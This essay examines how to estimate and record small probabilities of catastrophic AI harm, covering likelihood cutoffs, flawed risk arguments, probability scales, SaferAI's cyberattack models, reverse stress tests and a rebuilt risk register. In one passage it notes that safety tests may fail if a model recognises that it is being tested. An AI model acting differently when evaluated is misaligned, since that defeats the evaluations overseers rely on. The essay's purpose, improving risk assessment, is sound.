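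Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what governments might do with such figures. A 1% chance of billions of deaths is an enormous expected harm, which could seem to justify halting AI development. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

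A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that their own prediction, that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, also has no reference class or tested theory behind it. The reader also asked why governments should check that a policy is helpful if the risk is negligible but not check that it is helpful if the risk is high.

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that AI is not unusual in lacking objective probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to extract probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't avoid this by waiting, because doing nothing is also a choice.

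Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously, so the burden falls on anyone who wants to dismiss it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on anyone who wants to restrict other people. Each position seems right for a different decision. Weak evidence can justify investigating a danger, because that takes few resources and limits nobody's freedom, but a ban on open models needs much better evidence.

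Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't support likelihood cutoffs, though, because applying a cutoff requires a reliable estimate, as Hilton noted. They would presumably reject the cutoff along with the estimates.

### When severity has no limit

Risk scores that multiply probability by severity are also hard to apply to extinction. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would "appear to be infinite". Multiplying infinity by 1 in 10 or by 1 in a billion gives the same result, so the score can't show whether a safeguard has helped. Every model would fail, even if its developer had cut the risk a millionfold.

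One approach is the principle from British safety law that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible for a risk keeps reducing it until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This replaces an unanswerable question about the total risk with a narrower one about the next safeguard. The person may then accept the remaining risk but has to document it and the steps taken to reduce it, whereas a risk below a likelihood cutoff may never be recorded.

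The principle still requires a rough estimate of the improvement. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Counting only people alive today, that is worth

$$8 \text{ billion} \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right) = 400{,}000 \text{ expected lives}$$

Almost no safeguard a company could buy would be grossly disproportionate to that benefit. But if the company believed the risk was already 1 in a billion, halving it would save about four expected lives, and the same safeguard might seem too expensive. The principle also needs a maximum acceptable risk. If no practicable measure could reduce a 10% risk, the risk would be as low as reasonably practicable but still far too high.

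### One in a billion, if the argument is right

A figure of 1 in a billion deserves suspicion for the same reason as Anthropic's "very low": the argument behind it may be wrong. Ord and colleagues point out that a risk assessment really gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

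$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose the argument in an assessment puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw adds $0.001 \times 0.01$, or 1 in 100,000, to the risk. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the assessment, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

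Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of articles from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

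One of their examples is a safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole planet into more of the same. The study put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the machine had run for five years, two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, found an actual flaw. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only write safety studies on planets that have survived, so they would see a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, but it depends on new arguments that could also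 be wrong.

The space shuttle shows how large the error can be. Price recalls that NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster.

The weak point in the calculation is the estimate of the risk if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. The table holds the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 and varies only that estimate.

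| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so forecasters who allow for this are guessing. They can also easily overcorrect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider and suggests that its risk can't be much higher than the chance that its safety assessment is flawed, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The risk could be much lower, because most flawed safety assessments concern things that turn out to be safe anyway.

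More evidence can bring the estimated probability back down. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for giving three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. A 1% risk in those cases then adds 1 in 100 million to the total. For AI, it would be hard to find arguments that are independent. A test showing that a model can't do something dangerous and a test showing that it wouldn't try may both fail if the model can recognise when someone is testing it.

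So most single arguments can't establish that a risk is below a likelihood cutoff of 1 in a million. An assessor may have good reasons to think a risk is that low, but if the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the assessor also needs some reason to think the world would probably be safe even if it is wrong.

### Are the estimates for AI small?

The philosophers' examples involve far smaller probabilities than most published estimates for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the 20% probability of catastrophe that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave in 2023, and the 10–25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The paper argues for a treaty, which is a reason to choose worrying figures. But even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's threshold,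 the highest in the table of the coin game. The college graduates' answer of 1 in 30 million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but about 67 million times Monton's. Price thinks Pascal's mugging has little relevance to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

These estimates fall below cutoffs mainly when someone divides them up. A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.14% a year if spread evenly. If an assessor then divides each year's chance equally among eight pathways, five companies and four models per company, each entry is about 1 in 112,000. That is below the British government's old cutoff of 1 in 100,000 a year, although nobody would dismiss the original 10% as too small.

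These large estimates may be wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe and that each figure reflects one person's assumptions about things like the pace of progress and the difficulty of controlling AI. Someone who thinks Bengio's 20% should be 1 in a billion may have good arguments, but those arguments would have to be about AI and strong enough to support such a low number even after allowing for the chance that they are mistaken. A general rule about ignoring small probabilities can't replace them, because it applies only after someone has shown that the probability is small.

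The philosophical debate applies better to AI when the question is how much one person or project can change the outcome. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint because everyday actions have some infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Even if humanity were in considerable danger, this would be a poor reason to buy the pint. Larger efforts are harder to dismiss. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, which covers Kosonen's work, roughly estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. A funder who ignored every chance below 1 in 10,000 would reject this project and, for the same reason, 99 others like it. If their effects added up, the hundred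 projects would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and save 8 million expected lives.

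## Which methods keep rare catastrophes visible, and what do they cost?

Several of these methods take almost no effort, because they change only the wording of a form or add a line to a report. Those that try to work out where a small probability comes from take more, sometimes weeks of experts' time. None of the methods has a record of correctly forecasting rare AI catastrophes, so most of the evidence for them comes from other fields or from arithmetic.

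### Room for small answers

In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, researchers told people that a fictional painkiller caused side effects 0.1% of the time and a diarrhoea medicine 0.01% of the time, then asked them to estimate their own risk in whole percentages. The estimates were too high, but this was hard to avoid because the smallest possible answer above zero was 1%, which is 10 times the true figure for the painkiller and 100 times that for the diarrhoea medicine.

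A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same space, so the step from 0.1% to 0.01% is as wide as the step from 10% to 1%. Woloshin (2000), in *A new scale for assessing perceptions of chance*, tested an ordinary line from 0 to 100% with a magnifying glass drawn over the bottom end, which shows the range from 0 to 1% on a logarithmic scale. People judged six events on this scale, on two ordinary lines and on a form where they filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100,000 with the magnifier, compared with about 1 in 100 on the ordinary numbered line.

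On other measures the magnifier did about as well as the ordinary lines. The order in which people placed the events on it correlated 0.72 with their direct ranking of those events. When they repeated the exercise about two weeks later, their new answers correlated only 0.55 with their old ones, so a single answer is a rough guide to what someone thinks. The "1 in X" form did worst, which is another reason to doubt the college graduates' median of 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction.

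A finer scale can also push answers down too far. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, found that the magnifier scale lowered people's estimates of fairly likely events as well as rare ones, so a panel using it might understate a 10% chance of catastrophe. Organisers can check for this by giving half the experts a form with the standard scale. Each form would get fewer answers, but a large gap between the two would be a reason not to trust either.

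Examples of known risks can help people tell small probabilities apart. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) includes a likelihood scale in a workbook for assessing AI systems. Most levels on the scale cover a factor of ten, and each level has examples. Across the scale, these range from rolling a six on a die to winning a lottery jackpot.

Someone has to check the examples, though, because several of these are in the wrong band. A five-card poker hand is four of a kind about once in 4,200 deals and a straight flush about once in 70,000, but the table puts each in the other's band. It also puts three double sixes in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, when the chance is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who thought a catastrophe was about as likely as those dice rolls would record a probability at least 46 times too high.

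Even a correct ladder can influence the answers, as the examples may have done in the graduates' survey. An expert with no real opinion may choose a middle level, which in this workbook is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Organisers could give different experts different examples and see whether the answers change.

### The highest chance an expert can't rule out

Suppose two experts both put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%. One is confident that it is below 0.02%, while the other thinks it could be as high as 3%. A form with one box records the same answer for both. Adding a second box, for the highest probability the expert can't rule out, takes perhaps a minute per risk and records how much their uncertainty differs.

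If a survey asks experts for the highest probability they can't rule out, a cautious expert might write 100%, because they can't strictly rule out anything. A better question asks for an upper estimate, set so that the expert sees only a 1-in-20 chance that a well-informed group would go above it after a year's study. Analysts shouldn't use this upper estimate in place of the best estimate when they calculate expected harm, since that would treat every expert's worst fear as their actual belief. It is more useful as a reason to investigate. If the best estimate is below a likelihood cutoff and the upper estimate is above it, the panel doesn't know enough to drop the risk.

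### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Experts can also arrive at a very small probability without having to think about one. Wisakanto and colleagues split a misuse scenario into the chance that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes the harm:

$$P = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

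If an expert answers 50%, 2% and 5%, the product is 0.05%, the chance of the billion-death outcome in the invented register. All three answers fit on a form that takes whole percentages. The separate answers also show where experts disagree, which the product alone doesn't show.

Adding too many steps can make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain and each hesitation lowers the product. If an expert never goes above 80% for a single step, the estimate for a ten-step chain can't exceed 11%, even if the catastrophe is almost inevitable. Experts may also forget that each answer should assume the earlier steps have happened. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attackers, multiplying gives an attacker a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. But anyone who beats the first safeguard is probably skilled, and if such people have an even chance against each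 of the others, the figure is 2.5%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, adds that narrow steps force analysts to choose particular routes and miss others that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Different experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same step, so their combined answers describe no coherent scenario. SaferAI stops splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and leaves out steps that an attacker could skip. Analysts can also check the result with little effort by asking the panel for the overall probability. If that answer is ten times the product of the step estimates, the experts should find out why before anyone publishes either figure.

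### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI has developed its method mainly for AI-assisted cyberattacks, in six stages:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the steps to success and the damage from each successful attack.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
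4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do, that bear on each figure.
5. Ask experts how each figure would change if the hardest task an AI model could do were a particular task from the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage this year".

The simulation treats dissenting experts well. In each run it draws all the figures from the same expert, so a worried expert's view survives as a whole. (Bates's simulations of AI catastrophe mixed different people's answers within one chain.)

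The method is weaker on rare events. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, but SaferAI removes those that seem uncommon or unrealistic. It includes a few novel ones but acknowledges a bias towards attacks that have happened before, which it thinks may be reasonable for a 12-month forecast. The models could also include a "leak" term for routes to success that nobody has modelled, equivalent to a residual line, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity.

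Rare, enormous losses can disappear in the simulation too. SaferAI acknowledges that experts' ranges express their uncertainty about an average and not the variation between one attack and the next. Suppose there are 100 successful attacks a year. Most cost $1 million, but one in a thousand costs $1 billion, so the average is about $2 million. A model that knew this average exactly would put every year's damage at $200 million and the chance of a billion-dollar year at zero. The real chance that at least one of the 100 attacks is a billion-dollar one is

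$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

The curves SaferAI fits to the experts' figures also have a fixed maximum, beyond which the probability is zero. SaferAI says its method probably underestimates the total risk when the tail is heavy, and recommends modelling tail risks separately. In a companion paper, Touzet and colleagues list better methods for tail risks among the priorities for future research.

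Some evidence suggests that the process catches mistakes. SaferAI sent an expert reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to compare with. A false probability for loss of control would be much harder to spot.

Building a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the danger in question. At that rate, one panel would need about two years to model all 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. SaferAI has tried using language models as substitute experts, and their estimates followed much the same trend as those of one of two human groups. This could greatly reduce the expert time needed, provided that the language models don't all share the same blind spots.

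### Severity before likelihood

A likelihood cutoff does the most damage when assessors apply it before they have looked at severity. Reversing the order prevents this. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose which pathways to analyse by how much harm they might do, then assign each a severity level, and only then estimate the likelihood of harm at that level. The top severity level starts at 500 million deaths. A table turns the two levels into a score from 0 to 9, and the invented register comes out like this:

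| Outcome | Severity level (1–6) | Likelihood level (0–8) | Risk score (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths, 50% | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000 deaths, 10% | 3 | 7 or 8 | 6 or 7 |
| 10,000 deaths, 3% | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 million deaths, 0.5% | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 billion deaths, 0.05% | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The billion-death outcome now ranks first, whereas the British-style matrix put it last among the four largest. But the severity levels are so wide that the million-death outcome still ties with the 10,000-death one, which has only 6% as many expected deaths.

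A billion-death outcome would still score 6 if its probability were 1 in 50 million. Below 1 in a trillion, every outcome scores 0, however severe. This likelihood cutoff is so low that even the death of all eight billion people would contribute less than 0.01 expected deaths. The published table has no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an assessor who put extinction at 1 in a billion would have nowhere to record it.

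Wisakanto and colleagues also reject averaging. Assessors estimate separately and compare their reasons if their estimates differ a lot. The workbook then keeps the highest estimate that survives the discussion. This preserves high estimates from a well-informed minority, but it pushes scores up as teams grow. If each assessor has a 10% chance of mistakenly going one level too high and discussion doesn't correct it, a team of ten has a 65% chance of recording at least one such mistake. A register that keeps the highest estimate should therefore show the other estimates too.

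When they described the workbook, it was an early version in its first user tests, so there was little evidence of how well it works. They acknowledge that a thorough assessment requires a lot of time, specialists from several fields and good access to the AI system.

### A limit on what the list omits

An organisation that has to shorten its list can add up the risks it leaves out, as nuclear engineers do. For AI, it needs to limit both the combined probability of the omitted risks and their combined expected harm. A 1% limit on probability alone would let it drop the two worst rows of the invented register, and a limit on expected harm alone could let it drop the three most likely rows. An emergency plan should still cover a 50% chance of 100 deaths, even when something worse might happen.

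Someone has to estimate every omitted risk, which is part of the work a cutoff was meant to save, but rough upper limits are enough. If 40 minor risks each have at most a 0.1% chance of occurring and would each kill at most 500 people, the chance that at least one occurs is at most 4%, and together they add at most 20 expected deaths.

This test can't cover risks that nobody thought of, so the register also needs an "other" row with a number in it, because an empty row has no effect on the total. One way to choose the number is to check how many later serious incidents were not listed in earlier registers. If one in six was unlisted, there was one unlisted incident for every five listed, so the organisation could start by adding a fifth to the probability at each level of severity. It could then ask the panel to adjust the figure after reading examples of past surprises.

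This is a weak basis for estimating extreme outcomes, because a list that missed one in six ordinary incidents might miss a much larger share of unprecedented ones. Still, a stated figure is better than an implied zero because readers can criticise it.

### Curves and individual answers

Kaplan and Garrick's curve, which shows the chance of reaching each level of harm, is still the best single picture of a tail. SaferAI's statements about an X% chance of more than $Y in damage are points on such a curve. Analysts who already have the scenarios and probabilities can draw one in minutes. Most readers are more used to a ranked list, so they may need help reading it. If harm ranges from 100 deaths to a billion, both axes have to be logarithmic or the tail will be invisible.

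The organisers should publish the experts' individual answers with the curve, or at least the lowest, median and highest. For a large panel, they can plot every answer as a dot. On a panel of ten, colleagues might guess who gave the highest answer, which could make experts less candid. The organisers could then list the answers in order of size and give the reasons for the extreme ones in neutral wording.

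### Starting from the disaster

Some methods don't require a probability. In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. An AI company could assume that its model has contributed to a billion deaths and ask what must have happened first. Wisakanto and colleagues use this approach alongside forward analysis, which starts from the model's abilities. One of their examples begins with mass manipulation of society and works back to a model that understands human psychology very well, then to the reasoning skills and knowledge that such a model would need.

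This can be useful even if nobody agrees on the likelihood. If five different routes to disaster all require unsupervised access to a biology laboratory, controlling that access helps against all five. People with experience of other high-risk industries who reviewed the method particularly liked its combination of forward and backward analysis, though their approval doesn't show that it finds more dangers. A detailed story tends to feel more likely than it is, so a panel should estimate probabilities separately, preferably with people who didn't write the story.

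Governments can also ask how much a disaster would cost without asking how likely it is. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set up a programme under which the US government shares insurers' largest losses from terrorism. Every year the Treasury invents an attack and insurers estimate what it would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*.

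The invented attacks are specific. In the 2026 version, terrorists blow up a cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. They estimate losses such as property damage, lost business and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay. One modelled attack on nuclear plants came to more than $240 billion. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, which presumably doesn't include the insurers' staff time.

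The main attraction of scenario exercises is that insurers already have the staff and software to estimate the losses a scenario would cause. Lloyd's of London runs disaster scenarios too, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the American exercise in 2017. They accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and trigger others, which would make it much harder to price than a single terrorist attack, but they note that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001.

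Insurers' estimates would still miss much of the harm because they count only claims on policies. An uninsured death may add nothing to the total, and after human extinction nobody could make a claim. These estimates suit disasters somewhat larger than any so far, such as a cyberattack that shuts down several countries' hospitals.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would also calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful if insurers estimate only losses, since they could price an absurd scenario as easily as a realistic one. The theoretical version in *Dark Speculation* handles this better because underwriters assign probabilities as well as losses. A separate group writes the scenarios, and the process repeats, with each round adding some previously unimagined catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues find value in keeping the two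 groups independent.

The underwriters would have to choose carefully which event to assign a probability to. One Treasury scenario put a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The chance of exactly that is practically zero. It is more useful to estimate the chance of any radioactive attack on a large city, treating the Atlanta bomb as one example.

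Safety rules can also reduce the need for probabilities. Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They think AI needs both, but current models are too opaque for strong guarantees, so they recommend research into systems that developers can prove are safe. That could take many years, and risk registers need entries in the meantime.

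### The five-row register, rebuilt

Suppose a panel of ten experts revisits the invented register using these methods. Each expert gives a probability on a logarithmic scale and, in a second box, the highest probability they can't rule out. The register lists the most severe outcomes first, and an outcome gets its own row if it has at least a 1% chance of happening or would kill at least a million people.

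| Deaths | Mean chance over five years | Range of answers | Highest chance anyone couldn't rule out | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.05% | 0.01–0.4% | 3% | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 0.1–2% | 5% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 1–8% | 15% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5–20% | 30% | 100 |
| 100 | 50% | 30–70% | 80% | 50 |
| Unlisted outcomes, 1,000 or more | 2.7% | Set from past omissions | 10% | About 101,000 |
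| 40 minor risks left out | At most 4% together | Not collected | Not collected | At most 20 |

Eight experts put the billion-death outcome at 0.01%, one at 0.02% and one at 0.4%. The 0.4% answer accounts for four-fifths of the mean, so the organisers should ask that expert for their reasons. If the expert should have answered 0.01%, the mean would fall to 0.011% and the expected deaths to 110,000, still over 200 times the combined expected deaths for the three rows that passed the old 1% cutoff. At least one expert also couldn't rule out 3%, so this row most deserves a step-by-step model and a reverse stress test.

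The million-death outcome is better suited to a scenario that insurers can price, because insurance markets would probably survive it. The highest estimate any expert gave for it was 2%, twice the old cutoff, so even before the change, whether to drop it depended on which experts one believed.

The next three rows have the same means as before. They are at the bottom because of their severity, but two of them are likely enough that an emergency planner might read the page from the bottom up. An organisation using the new format can still give these outcomes most of its daily attention.

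The line for unlisted outcomes adds a fifth to the probability at each level of harm, on the assumption that earlier registers missed one in six serious incidents. Nearly all of its 101,000 expected deaths come from a 0.01% chance of an unlisted disaster that kills a billion people. The 101,000 estimate is the least reliable number on the page but also the second largest, which is a good reason to update it whenever something happens that wasn't on the list.

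The last line covers the minor risks. They add at most 0.003% to the expected deaths, and the organisation can list them in an appendix.

Adding up the rows gives the chance of exceeding each level of harm:

| Deaths | Register with a 1% cutoff | Rebuilt register |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 13% | 16% |
| 10,000 or more | 3% | 4.3% |
| 1 million or more | No entry | 0.66% |
| 1 billion or more | No entry | 0.06% |

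(This assumes the outcomes never happen together. Allowing for overlaps would lower the top figures slightly.) The two versions are nearly the same for someone planning for ordinary emergencies, and differ mainly for someone deciding whether to prepare for a million deaths. The new page has seven lines, up from three in the shortened register.

### False precision and a flood of speculation

A figure such as 0.05% looks like a measurement, and people will eventually reuse it and forget where it came from. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that low probabilities are hard to judge and check, and that another team might not reproduce their results. They therefore use bands that each cover a factor of ten, and they put breadth ahead of accuracy, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". On their scale the billion-death row would read "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", which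 represents the uncertainty better than 0.05% does.

The panel's estimates are imprecise, but they are good enough to decide which risks belong in the register, though not to rank them exactly or calculate a budget. If the panel overstated the billion-death risk tenfold and understated the million-death risk tenfold, both would actually have 50,000 expected deaths, so the ranking of the two is unreliable. But each would still have far more expected deaths than the three milder rows combined, even if the panel had understated those tenfold as well.

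The objection about speculation is harder to answer, because a rule that admits every outcome with a million deaths also admits any that someone makes up. Organisers can limit this by giving a separate row only to outcomes for which someone can describe how an AI system could lead to the harm. The rest share the row for unlisted outcomes, so a hundred invented disasters would add no rows. If the panel gave each a 1-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, together they would add 800 expected deaths, about 0.1% of the register's total. If it gave each a 1-in-1,000 chance, the probabilities would add up to 10%, and the organisers could ask whether the panel believed that.

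Somebody has to read every route to catastrophe in the register, and a fluent writer or a language model can produce a plausible-sounding route to almost any catastrophe. An organisation could merge routes that have the same safeguards, and ask for a step-by-step estimate only where the result could change what it does. It could also delete routes when evidence counts against them, which is easier to do openly if the register records why each one was included.

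A small organisation might need an extra day's work to make its form accept 0.01%, add a line for unlisted outcomes and publish the range of answers. Full models like SaferAI's make sense only for the few rows with the most expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the number of deaths by the highest probability that someone couldn't rule out. In the rebuilt register, that is the billion-death row, with 30 million expected deaths, compared with 50,000 for the million-death row.
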